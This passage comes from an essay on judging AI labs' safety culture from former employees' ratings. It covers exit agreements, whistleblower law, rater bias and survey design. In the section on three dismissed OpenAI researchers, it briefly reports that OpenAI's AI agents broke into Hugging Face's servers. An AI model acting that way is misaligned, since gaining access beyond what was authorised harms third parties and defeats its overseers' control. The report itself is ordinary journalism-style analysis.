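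The same states also passed other reforms, such as harassment training, that may have made workplaces better, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. The working paper, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), uses a survey of 33,000 workers to measure how common the agreements were in each industry, from 41% of workers in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. It then combines three comparisons: reviews before and after each law, industries with many agreements against industries with few, and the three states against the rest of the country. A reform that improved every workplace in California equally would cancel out, because the method picks up a change only if it was larger where more workers had signed.

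In the 2022 version, which used about 3.7 million reviews from 2015 to mid-2021, the estimated effect was −0.270 stars for an industry where every worker had signed. About 60% of workers had signed in the average industry, so the average fall was 0.270 × 0.6, or 0.16 stars, which is 4.7% of the mean rating of 3.48. The published version has a somewhat larger effect. Its main results appear in the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026):

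- The average employer rating fell by about 6%.
- Mentions of harassment rose by 24%.
- The section of each review for a job's drawbacks grew about 8% longer, while the section for its advantages stayed the same length.
- Ratings fell mostly at employers that already had low ratings, and the spread between employers in the same labour market widened.

The favourable section stayed the same length while the unfavourable one grew, which suggests that reviewers had not simply started writing more about everything.

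In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited these agreements. This suggests that ratings didn't fall because workplaces got worse. If conditions were improving as ratings fell, the 6% figure may understate how much criticism the agreements had suppressed.

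The evidence has weaknesses. Only three states changed their laws. When Sockin and colleagues assigned the laws to three random states and repeated the analysis 500 times, about 5% of the runs produced a fall at least as large as the real one, which is borderline by the usual standards. New Jersey, which had the narrowest law, showed no clear effect by itself. The widening spread was also noisy in the 2022 version. News coverage of the agreements accounted for about a fifth of the fall in ratings, so some workers may have been responding to publicity rather than to the laws.

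Sockin and colleagues found no clear difference between current and former employees, which mildly supports applying their result to former lab employees. The size of the effect may differ at AI labs, though. Glassdoor reviewers are protected by anonymity, but a former safety researcher on a panel of 20 may be easy to identify, which would make contracts matter more. But the state laws freed workers to talk about illegal conduct, and most failures of safety culture are legal. The 6% figure therefore shows that contracts can raise ratings noticeably, but it shouldn't be subtracted from a lab's score.

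### Why different contracts make labs hard to compare

If every lab used the same contract and it silenced the same share of critics at each, scores would be too high, but the ranking of the labs might still be correct. The Glassdoor results suggest that even this is optimistic, because the agreements helped low-rated employers most, which made good and bad employers look more alike.

Different contracts cause worse problems. The invented lab with 100 leavers had a true mean of 3.2, but outsiders heard 2.4. Now suppose the lab introduces a strict exit agreement that cuts the share of critics who speak from 30% to 10%. Four of its 40 critics and three satisfied people remain, and their mean is

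$$\frac{4 \times 2 + 3 \times 4}{7} = 2.86$$

The published score has improved by almost half a point, though nothing inside the lab has changed. It is also closer to the truth, but only because two errors partly offset each other. Critics are more willing to speak, which lowers the mean, but the agreement stops many of them, which raises it. If the agreement cut the critics' response rate to 5%, the mean would be exactly 3.2, from five people. Any lower rate would make the mean too high. An analyst who sees only the score can't tell which of these situations applies.

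A strict agreement can also reverse the ranking of two labs. Suppose a second lab has a worse culture, with 60 critics, 40 satisfied leavers and a true mean of 2.8. It uses the strict agreement, and the first lab uses none. Outsiders hear from six critics and two satisfied leavers at the second lab, for a mean of 2.5. The first lab's mean is still 2.4, so the second lab ranks higher despite its worse culture.

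### Whether the law protects people who have left

Whistleblower laws can override some of these contracts, but most of these laws protect only certain reports to certain recipients. A former employee filling in a researcher's questionnaire needs to know whether the law covers people who have left and whether it covers disclosures to researchers.

| Law | People who have left | Protected recipients | Status in December 2026 |
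|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its whistleblower section does not mention them | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues with power to act | In force |
| EU whistleblower directive, with Article 87 of the AI Act | Covered | Internal channels and authorities; the public under certain conditions | In force in the EU |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Covered, including former contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues with power to act | Bill in Congress |

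California's law matters most in practice because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. The whistleblower section of SB 53, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), bans developers of the most capable models from making or enforcing a contract that stops a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken the state's AI safety rules. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who saw a launch go ahead too early would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

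The text doesn't settle whether a covered employee keeps this protection after leaving. Someone who signed a gagging clause while employed could argue that the lab had no right to enter into it and so can't enforce it later. That argument is less certain for someone who signed when leaving. The law also requires labs to tell staff about their rights. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists workplace notices and information for new hires as ways to do this. People who left before the law took effect in January 2026 would have received neither.

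California's earlier law, the one in the Glassdoor study, had been in force for more than five years when Vox revealed OpenAI's exit papers. It protects disclosures of unlawful acts in the workplace, but cutting a safety test short is usually legal. The 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the Right to Warn letter in June 2024 were worried about the same gap. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, while the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

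European law is clearer about former employees. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive expressly covers people whose working relationship has ended, and contracts can't waive its protections. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of that act, from August 2, 2026 under the act's original timetable. A former employee can go public if, for example, the authorities have failed to act on a report or there is an imminent danger to the public interest. But the directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, not low opinions of a lab's safety culture. It also offers little to staff in San Francisco, or in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

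The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would come closest to filling the gap. It would explicitly cover former employees and former contractors, and ban retaliation in the terms of both employment and "post-employment". It would protect reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company broke no law. No contract could waive these rights. The bill was still in a Senate committee on June 5, 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, and in August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the pending proposals. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

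A separate House bill, introduced in October 2026, would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at current or former workplaces that fall under the Federal Trade Commission's authority, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026).

Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill lists journalists or academic researchers among the recipients of protected disclosures. Even if Congress passed the Senate bill, a former employee would have legal protection when describing a dangerous launch to a senator but not when describing it to a survey team.

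### What the labs promise

If OpenAI has kept to what it announced in May 2024, its standard exit papers have had no non-disparagement clause since then. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the clauses existed. Allowing that disclosure addresses the secrecy that had made OpenAI's agreements so effective.

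Whistleblowing policies are mostly for current staff who want to report a concern, rather than for former employees. The Information reported that OpenAI had updated its policy after Anthropic took similar steps, and that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one company, which The Information did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

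A lab's published policy is a poor substitute for the agreement a former employee signed. Staff who left the same lab in 2018, 2023 and 2026 may have signed three different agreements, and people who negotiated a settlement may have unique terms. Researchers should ask each lab for a blank copy of every exit form it has used, with the dates it was in use. If the lab refuses, one former employee who is free to share a form can supply the wording for many others who left in the same period. An analyst can then use the departure dates on the roster to estimate which restrictions each person faced, including people who never reply.

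### Asking raters about their contracts

The obvious question, "Have you signed a non-disparagement agreement?", is a bad one. Someone with a secrecy clause like OpenAI's would break it by answering yes. A better form asks about freedom, which free people can confirm safely, and gives everyone the same way out:

1. Are you free to criticise this lab in public? (Yes / I can't or would rather not answer)
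2. Are you free to describe internal events that the lab has not made public? (Yes, all / Yes, some / I can't or would rather not answer)
3. If the lab released you from any restriction, did it do so in a document that both sides signed, or only in a message? (Signed document / Message / Doesn't apply, or I can't or would rather not answer)
4. Could the lab still cancel your shares or prevent you from selling them? (Yes / No / I can't or would rather not answer)
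5. Did any of this change the scores you gave or the questions you skipped? (Yes / No / I can't or would rather not answer)

The last option for each question deliberately covers both raters who can't answer and raters who don't want to. Researchers would learn more from two separate options, but a rater who ticked "I can't" would come close to admitting that an agreement exists. Researchers should also pay for a lawyer who works for the raters, not the study, to advise them before they answer.

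Each rating question needs an "I can't discuss this" option, separate from "I don't know". A safety researcher who can't discuss a launch and an accountant who never heard about it will both give no rating, but only the researcher's refusal suggests that information exists. Analysts should not replace either missing rating with the midpoint of the scale, and they should publish the number of refusals for each lab and question.

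Suppose, in another invented example, that 20 former employees from each of two labs rate from 1 to 5 how good their lab was at waiting for safety tests to finish before a launch. At the first lab, all 20 answer and the mean is 3.0. At the second, 12 answer with a mean of 3.5 and eight choose "I can't or would rather not answer". The second lab's mean would be 2.5 if all eight had given a 1, and 4.1 if they had all given a 5. The report should show that range beside the 3.5, because the missing ratings could put the second lab below the first or further above it.

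## Grievance, loyalty and personal stake

A former employee who is legally free to speak may still have personal reasons to rate a lab too harshly or too kindly. Companies and journalists tend to look for such reasons in critics, whose quarrels are often public. People who speak well of a former employer can also have personal reasons, such as friendships or shares in the company, but outsiders can't easily see them.

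### What pulls ratings down and up

Someone who lost a job, a team or an internal argument may want to hurt the lab or prove that they were right. Leike had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI. The team disbanded around the time he left, and he then criticised the company for investing too little in its work, as Axios reported in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Few people were better placed to know what the team lacked, but he may also have been biased, since most managers think their own team deserves more.

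People who move to a rival have a reason to believe they chose the better company. People who become advocates may find that strong warnings bring them attention and funding, though advocacy can also make a person more careful. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, hoped to found or join a nonprofit, partly because people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from industry. His farewell post complained that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. But Fortune (2024) noted that he made no overt attacks on the company, and that Altman was among those who commented on a draft. Someone who wants to influence AI policy may need to stay on good terms with the labs.

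Former employees who rate a lab generously probably do so most often because they have friends who still work there. Mrinank Sharma wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had wanted to say goodbye "honestly, lovingly" before a period of quiet. Pride also encourages generous ratings, because a low rating for the years a rater worked at the lab is partly a low rating of their own work. Some former employees also hope to return, as Lilian Weng reportedly did at OpenAI.

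Shares in the old lab give a former employee a reason to protect its reputation, and shares in a rival do the opposite. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This is more persuasive from him than from a contented Anthropic shareholder, though in four months there he had little time to see such a compromise. He also said that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI", an opinion that fits his financial interest in OpenAI.

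### Which way leavers lean

Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that most leavers soften their criticism, at least when talking to the employer. Lefkowitz and Katz (1969) compared the reasons people gave for leaving in exit interviews with the reasons they gave later in a questionnaire, and found only weak agreement. König, Richter and Isak write in *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints* that the leavers appeared to have withheld opinions in the interview and offered more socially acceptable reasons. Researchers in the United States and elsewhere have since found similar distortion.

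The setting of exit interviews helps explain this. In König and colleagues' sample, the direct supervisor conducted 81% of the interviews, and about 60% took place in the employee's last two days. Few people who still need a reference will tell their manager that bad management drove them out.

Stehlík (2024), in *Are people during exit surveys more honest in their responses*, matched exit surveys with the same people's last staff survey before they left. People who named their direct manager as the main reason for leaving had already scored that manager lower than other leavers had. The gap was smaller when the two surveys were further apart. For safer complaints, about flexible working and career growth, the gap hardly changed with time.

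One explanation is that staff hide criticism of a manager until they are about to leave. Another is that relations with a manager can sour quickly. Stehlík urges caution about his result because it comes from one sample dataset and from people who chose to answer both surveys. Still, his comparison and the 1969 one both suggest that people become franker as they get further from the employer. Neither followed the same people before, during and after their departure, and both concern reasons for leaving rather than ratings of safety.

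In 2017, König and colleagues surveyed 164 Germans who had voluntarily left a job. They measured residual commitment, the attachment a person still feels to a former employer, with statements such as "I am proud that I was part of this company in the past". Other statements measured how much people had complained about the company, for example to friends. Both scales ran from 1 to 5.

| | Had an exit interview (67 people) | Had none (97 people) |
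|---|---|---|
| Residual commitment | 2.93 | 2.37 |
| Complaining | 2.03 | 2.30 |

Across all 164 people, commitment averaged about 2.6 and complaining about 2.2. Both are below the midpoint of 3, so the typical leaver in this sample was neither very loyal nor very vocal.

The interviews may not have caused the difference between the columns. People who resigned politely were more likely to get an interview (60 of 131, compared with 7 of the 33 who left on worse terms), and they may have liked the company more to begin with. Much of the difference was also associated with how fairly people felt the company had treated them as they left. Adjusting for that reduced the gap in commitment from 0.56 to 0.30 points and the gap in complaining from 0.27 to 0.07.

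If fair treatment during a departure does lead people to rate a lab more favorably, a lab could improve its ratings by handling departures well, without becoming any safer. A questionnaire should therefore include a separate question about how the lab treated the rater during the departure. Otherwise raters may express their feelings about that treatment in their answers about launches.

This doesn't mean that public testimony from former AI lab employees is too kind, because a few severe critics may write essays while a mild majority talk only to their managers. On a panel drawn from everyone who has left a lab, though, leniency may be as large a problem as spite.

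### What a motive can discredit

A dismissed engineer might say that a model launched on March 3 with two safety tests unfinished. Anyone with access to the test log can check that claim, and the engineer's anger or sincerity has no bearing on whether it is true.

Motives matter more when no record exists, because the listener then depends on the speaker's honesty. They also affect which facts a person mentions. Someone with a grudge could describe two bad launches accurately and leave out ten careful ones, and someone with many friends at the lab could describe the careful ones and leave out the bad. Asking about every launch in order, as an interviewer could with Robinson's 12, makes such omissions harder.

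An analyst can't use logs to settle a judgement such as "the lab took too little care", and resentment or pride can influence that judgement without the rater noticing. The judgement may still be right, but the motive gives the analyst a reason to check whether people with different motives agree.

### Todor Markov's declaration

In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to consider their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. One of them, Todor Markov, had become a researcher at Anthropic. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) describes his declaration, in which he called OpenAI CEO Sam Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about how much he knew of the company's exit agreements. Markov also called OpenAI's charter, which pledges that AGI will benefit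 all of humanity, a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic employees.

OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman. It said in a statement that the nonprofit would remain in place and that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. Markov told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

This makes his declaration a statement against interest, meaning one that the speaker stands to lose money, position or standing by making. American courts sometimes admit second-hand reports of such statements, on the reasoning that a sensible person would make one only if they believed it. That is a good reason to think the speaker is sincere, but a much weaker reason to think the speaker is right.

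A likelihood ratio shows the difference. It compares how likely a person is to make a statement if it is true with how likely they are to make it if it is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{false})}$$

In an invented example, 40% of former staff who were in a position to know would report a skipped safety test if the lab had skipped it. If the lab hadn't, 10% would still report it, 8% out of spite and 2% through an honest mistake. Such a report is therefore four times as likely if the lab skipped the test, so a reader who began at even odds should be 80% confident that the lab skipped it after hearing one report.

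If speaking costs people their shares, and this silences half of the truthful people, half of the mistaken ones and seven-eighths of the spiteful ones, the ratio becomes 20% to 2%, or 10, and the reader should be 91% confident. Even if it silenced every spiteful person, the ratio would only reach 20, because people who are sincerely wrong will give up their shares as readily as people who are right. Honest error is a larger part of the risk with a judgement like "low integrity", so the loss of shares adds less to the reader's confidence.

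The size of a shareholding can also overstate what someone gave up by speaking. To use invented figures, if Markov had $1 million in OpenAI shares, a victory for Musk would have cut their value by 30%, and the declaration made that victory one percentage point more likely, then his expected loss from speaking was $3,000. Kokotajlo, by contrast, risked his whole holding by refusing to sign one document. Any Anthropic shares Markov owned might also have gained value from OpenAI's troubles.

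Markov's equity is a fair answer to anyone who says he spoke for money, but it doesn't remove the influence of working at a rival every day. His claims also need to be judged separately. Altman's signature on the leaked exit papers casts doubt on his denial, whoever points it out, but it can't show what he remembered or intended. Markov went further and inferred that Altman was probably misleading staff about other important matters. To assess that inference, an analyst would want to hear from those of the other 11 former employees who had not gone to a competitor.

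### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni all worked on safety and had posted regularly about it in the preceding weeks, according to *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (The Straits Times, 2026). Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

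A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they followed the company's norms at the time. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports further details that they posted on social media.

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that examined the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, with no examples and nothing in writing.
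- Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed. In his exit call, he says, OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, that it failed to do so, and that she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes.

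Balesni called the firings "pretextual", and all three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI's account is much shorter. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that a "thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but didn't say what each person had done. It told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo it gave NPR said "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" and expressed strong agreement with the recommendations in the letter.

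Both sides have an interest in being believed. The researchers need to find other jobs in a field where employers care about secrecy, and OpenAI needs its remaining safety staff to trust it. But much of the dispute is about what happened, so records could settle parts of it. There should be records of Wang's requests to the IT department and her report to the executive. OpenAI's investigators presumably wrote down which policies they thought each person had broken, and when those policies took effect. The dates matter because the researchers say OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work.

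The accounts could also both be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule selectively. The best test would be whether other employees broke the same rules and kept their jobs. Speaking publicly about safety is very unlikely to have been enough by itself to get someone fired, because by the researchers' own count 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition to slow down frontier AI. The researchers' narrower claim, that working closely with outside safety groups had become dangerous, could still be true.

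Someone collecting ratings can include the three without first deciding who is right. Their letter is kinder to OpenAI than one would expect if they were motivated only by grievance. They write that staff used to be able to raise concerns and disagree openly, and that they are "immensely proud" to have been part of the team. This praise also helps their argument, because the fear they describe looks worse when compared with that earlier openness. Still, on a fixed scale they might give OpenAI a high score for the year before their dismissal and a very low one for the dismissal itself, and a single overall question would hide that difference. They know how frightened staff became afterwards only from what former colleagues tell them.

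### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and resigned about three months before publishing an open letter in November 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) praises the company's alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation and its decision to delay training its next frontier model.

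Zarkesh mainly criticises the belief that Anthropic must stay ahead because its competitors would do less good. He argues that people who hold this belief can find an altruistic reason to compromise on safety whenever caution might threaten the company's lead. He also argues that they have a reason to think badly of other labs, because Anthropic's own speed is harder to defend if OpenAI's intentions are good. As evidence, he cites Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Anyone can confirm the removal by comparing versions of the policy, whatever Zarkesh's motives, but his view that competitive pressure caused it is a judgement.

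He had doubts while he worked at Anthropic, but he "didn't fully appreciate the extent of [his] own motivated reasoning" until he left. If his experience is common, current employees can sincerely give answers that are too favourable, and anonymity won't correct them. Former employees would then be better judges, partly because they no longer need to believe that their work is good for the world.

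Leaving may also have exchanged one set of influences for another. In the three months after he resigned, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, AI safety people and journalists, who have biases of their own. A person who has given up a job at Anthropic also has a reason to believe that leaving was right. We can't tell from his letter whether he was thinking more clearly or had been influenced by the people he was talking to. A researcher could help distinguish the two by asking departing staff to rate the lab on their last day, repeating the same questions six months later, and recording what each person had learned about the lab in between.

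Zarkesh probably has a financial reason not to criticize Anthropic. Coxon said that the company's shares vest after six months, and Zarkesh worked there for nearly two years, so he likely earned some. Zarkesh calls Anthropic's attitude to its competitors and China "dogmatic and hawkish", and Coxon similarly complained of paranoia about OpenAI and China. Their agreement is some evidence for the criticism because their jobs and shareholdings differed. But Zarkesh published his letter 11 weeks after Coxon's remarks became public, so the two opinions may not be independent.

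### Recording stakes and comparing groups

A short form can record these interests for every rater, including the ones who seem to have none.

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for exit | Resigned over safety, resigned for another reason, team closed, or dismissed | Possible grievance, but also different knowledge |
| Present employer | Rival lab, other AI company, government or nonprofit, or outside AI | Loyalty to the new employer |
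| Equity | Shares in the rated lab, a rival, both or neither | Shares in the lab favour high scores, and shares in a rival favour low ones |
| Litigation | Party or witness in a case involving the lab, and for which side | A legal position to defend |
| Public advocacy | Paid, unpaid or none | Earlier public statements to stay consistent with |
| Time since leaving | Months | Candour may grow while memory fades |

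Every field needs a "would rather not answer" option, as the questions about contracts do. Where the lab and the rater disagree about why the rater was dismissed, as with Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the form should say "dismissed, reason disputed". Whoever fills in missing fields from public sources should do it before seeing the ratings, so that a harsh score doesn't lead them to judge the rater as more aggrieved.

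Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that a recruiter asked whether he wanted to pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity. Someone who made such a pledge would gain less personally from a high share price, but might still want one to benefit the causes the money will support.

Vendrov also warns that he wrote down very little while he was there, and that the memories he shares lean towards emotionally intense moments, because these are easier to recall and he thinks sharing them respects the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. A researcher who wants to know how often launches waited for tests should therefore prefer people who left recently, even if those who left years ago are franker.

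The form is most useful for comparing groups of raters. In an invented example, 30 former employees rate from 1 to 5 whether their lab took enough care. They also report what share of the launches they worked on were held until a safety test was finished.

| Group | Raters | "The lab took enough care" | Launches that waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 5 | 2.0 | 30% |
| Resigned, with shares in the lab | 15 | 3.4 | 32% |
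| Resigned, without shares in the lab | 10 | 2.9 | 31% |

The mean rating for care is 3.0. Excluding the dismissed raters as biased raises it to 3.2. Also excluding the shareholders, who have a motive too, lowers it to 2.9. Excluding only the raters whose motives are easy to see would therefore shift the score in the lab's favour.

In the last column, all three groups report nearly the same share of delayed launches, so the dismissed raters seem to be judging similar events more severely, not inventing them. If they had reported 10% instead, the analyst would need to check whether they had worked on different launches before blaming resentment.

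With only five dismissed raters, the true difference between their ratings and everyone else's could plausibly be anything from about 0.2 to 2.2 points, if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. A correction calculated from this panel would therefore be very unreliable.

A statistical correction could also remove real information, because the event that made someone resign may be the reason they gave the lab a low rating. Raising that rating to match those of people who left for better pay would discard evidence of what the person saw. Correcting for former employees' remaining loyalty has the same problem, since the lab's carelessness may be what weakened it. The analyst should include everyone in the main result, show each group's scores beside it, and report how much the overall score changes when each group is left out.

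## Choosing raters and collecting comparable ratings

A former employee who is free to speak and has no stake in the result may still know too little to rate a lab. Researchers who study organisations often learn about a whole company by questioning a few key informants, whom they choose for what they know rather than for how well they represent everyone else. According to van de Vijver and Ivens in *An empirical analysis of multiple respondents’ perceptual gaps in dyadic research*, the standard is that an informant must know the subject and be willing to reveal everything relevant about it. Contracts and personal stakes mostly affect willingness, so knowledge needs to be checked separately.

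### Who knows enough to rate a lab

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the method an early success in 1955. Three informants who did not serve on the ships ranked ten submarine crews by morale. Their ranking correlated at 0.9 with one based on anonymous morale ballots from all the crew members. That is about as much disagreement as would result from swapping two separate pairs of crews in a perfect ranking, with the crews in each pair two places apart.

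Those informants could compare all ten crews, but few former lab employees can make that kind of comparison between labs. Someone who has worked only at OpenAI can describe its safety culture in detail without knowing whether Anthropic's is better.

*Conducting interorganizational research using key informants* (Kumar, Stern and Anderson, 1993) identifies two obstacles to using several informants instead of one: choosing them and getting them to agree. To choose them, it suggests checking each informant's competence. Job titles would have been a poor substitute in the paper's own data, because sales managers and fleet managers at the same firm gave significantly different reports of its relationship with a dealer.

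At AI labs, job titles are a poor guide to what former employees can rate. A former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that safety procedures were "very siloed" even for people working there: "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". This person could pass an employment check and still be unable to rate whether OpenAI kept its safety promises, but they can credibly report that at least some staff could not find out.

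Two former employees may also have held the same job at different times, and each can speak with authority only about their own time in it. For example, "former head of preparedness at OpenAI" describes both Aleksander Mądry and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. Obsolete reports that OpenAI removed Mądry from the job, which involved managing catastrophic risks, in July 2024. Candela had left it for an internship on a healthcare team some weeks before outsiders learned of his move in 2025.

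Choosing the most senior people available would bias the ratings. Van de Vijver and Ivens surveyed 82 people in six groups, one for each side of three buyer-supplier relationships. In five groups, senior staff rated their own top management's commitment higher than working-level staff did, and in the sixth the two levels tied. Each level of a group had only 4 to 12 people. The researchers suggest that working-level staff see more of the daily problems, while senior staff are partly rating their own work. A lab's former executives would also be partly rating their own work if they rated its launch decisions.

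A better check is to ask raters what they did: how many launches they worked on, for how many of those they saw the safety test results before the decision, and whether they were in the meeting or on the message thread when someone could have stopped the launch. Their answers may show that they are qualified to rate some questions and not others. For example, an engineer who ran the tests may know exactly which ones were unfinished but not why the launch went ahead.

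Even a well-placed informant shouldn't be the only rater. *Using single informants to study group choice* found that majority rule among several informants predicted 104 group purchasing decisions in organisations significantly better than one informant's answers did. Launches are group decisions too. *An empirical assessment of key informant approaches in quantitative organizational research* notes that single informants are especially unreliable on complex subjects.

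When informants disagree, an analyst can give more weight to those who know more. *Informants in organizational marketing research* (Van Bruggen, Lilien and Kacker, 2002) found that weighting answers by informants' competence or confidence produced more accurate estimates than a simple average. Suppose someone who was present for every launch decision gives a lab 2 out of 5 for waiting for safety tests, and two people who were present for only a few both give it 4. The simple average is 3.3. If the first person's score counts three times as much as each of the others, the average falls to 2.8.

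But that research used a simulated market, where researchers could check estimates against correct answers. Nobody knows the correct score for a lab's safety culture, so nobody can show that three is the right weight. Weighting by confidence is particularly risky because people who left in anger may be surer of their judgements than people who left for better pay. An analyst who uses weights should base them on access, fix them before seeing any scores, and also publish the unweighted average.

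### Writing the questionnaire

Researchers can use the roster of leavers to decide whom to invite, but they still need to confirm that each person who replies is the person on the list. A payslip with the salary blacked out or confirmation from a former colleague who has already passed the check would be enough. Someone other than the analyst should handle these documents and replace each name with a code.

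The researcher also has to specify the period that people are rating. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) reports that Calvin French-Owen worked at OpenAI for just over a year, during which its staff grew from 1,000 to 3,000. By the end, he had been there longer than 70% of his colleagues. A rating of "OpenAI" without dates could therefore refer to the company he joined or the one three times its size that he left.

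Ratings are easier to compare across labs if they cover fixed calendar periods. Raters may find "your last twelve months at the lab" easier to remember, but one person may then rate 2024 and another 2026. The researcher could ask for separate answers for each half-year from January 2025 and let people skip any when they weren't at the lab. This makes the form longer, so it should have few questions.

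Questions about events should come before requests for scores. A rater who begins by giving a lab 2 out of 5 may then search their memory for launches that justify the 2. Asking about each launch first gives the rater a chance to notice that most launches waited for their tests, or that none did, before scoring the whole period.

The scale should describe behaviour. If it uses labels such as "very poor" and "excellent", one rater might apply the standards of a nuclear plant and another those of a software company. The example scale below makes this less likely.

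| Score | What usually happened when a safety test was unfinished on the planned launch date |
|---|---|
| 1 | The launch went ahead, and nobody with authority discussed the test |
| 2 | Managers discussed the test, then launched on time without recording a reason |
| 3 | Managers launched on time, but recorded a reason and added a temporary safeguard |
| 4 | Managers limited the release to a small group until staff finished the test |
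| 5 | The launch waited, even when a competitor was about to release a rival model |

A scale like this measures one practice, so the form needs several scales. Others could cover what happens to staff who object to a launch, or how managers respond when a monitoring system raises an alarm. The wording also has to mean the same thing at every lab. One company may call a release to 500 outside testers a launch while another calls it research, so the form should define a launch, perhaps as the first time people outside the company can use the model.

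The "I don't know" option is better worded as "I could not see this", so people like Obsolete's source can report that they had no access. If 15 of 20 former safety staff could not see whether their lab kept its published promises, readers should know that, whatever scores the other five gave.

Anonymity is hard to protect when a team had six members and two have left. Even with names removed, readers can sometimes work out a person's score by subtraction. For example, if a study publishes a mean of 3.00 for all 20 raters and 3.11 for the 19 who were not dismissed, the totals are 60 and 59, so the one dismissed rater gave a 1. Former managers will know who that was.

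A sensible rule is to publish a group's score only if at least five raters are in the group and at least five are outside it. Researchers collect the conflict-of-interest form to compare ratings by raters' motives, and this rule limits those comparisons. Smaller groups can be merged, even if this hides an interesting difference. Researchers should tell raters the rule before they answer and let them see any quotation before it is published.

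### How much agreement proves

Once the scores are in, the analyst can measure how closely people from the same lab agree. The usual index compares the spread of their scores with the spread expected from people who know nothing and tick every box on a five-point scale equally often. Such guesses have a variance of 2, so the index is

$$r = 1 - \frac{s^2}{2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the actual scores. It is 1 if everyone gives the same score and 0 if the scores are as spread out as the guesses. Many researchers want at least 0.7 before they treat an average as describing the organisation and not just the people who answered.

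In an invented example, five former employees of one lab give scores of 4, 4, 3, 4 and 3. The mean is 3.6, the variance is 0.3 and $r$ is 0.85. Five from another lab give 5, 5, 4, 2 and 2. The mean is also 3.6, but the variance is 2.3 and $r$ is −0.15. A negative value means that the raters disagree more than people guessing at random would, which often happens when they split into two groups. If the two people who gave a 2 worked on safety and the others worked on products, the analyst should report a separate score for each group, because the overall mean hides the difference between them.

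High agreement is less impressive than it looks, because people who know nothing tend to avoid the ends of a scale. If they tossed a coin to choose between 3 and 4, their scores would have a variance of only 0.25. Measured against that variance, the first lab's $r$ falls from 0.85 to −0.2, so five coin-tossers could easily have produced its scores.

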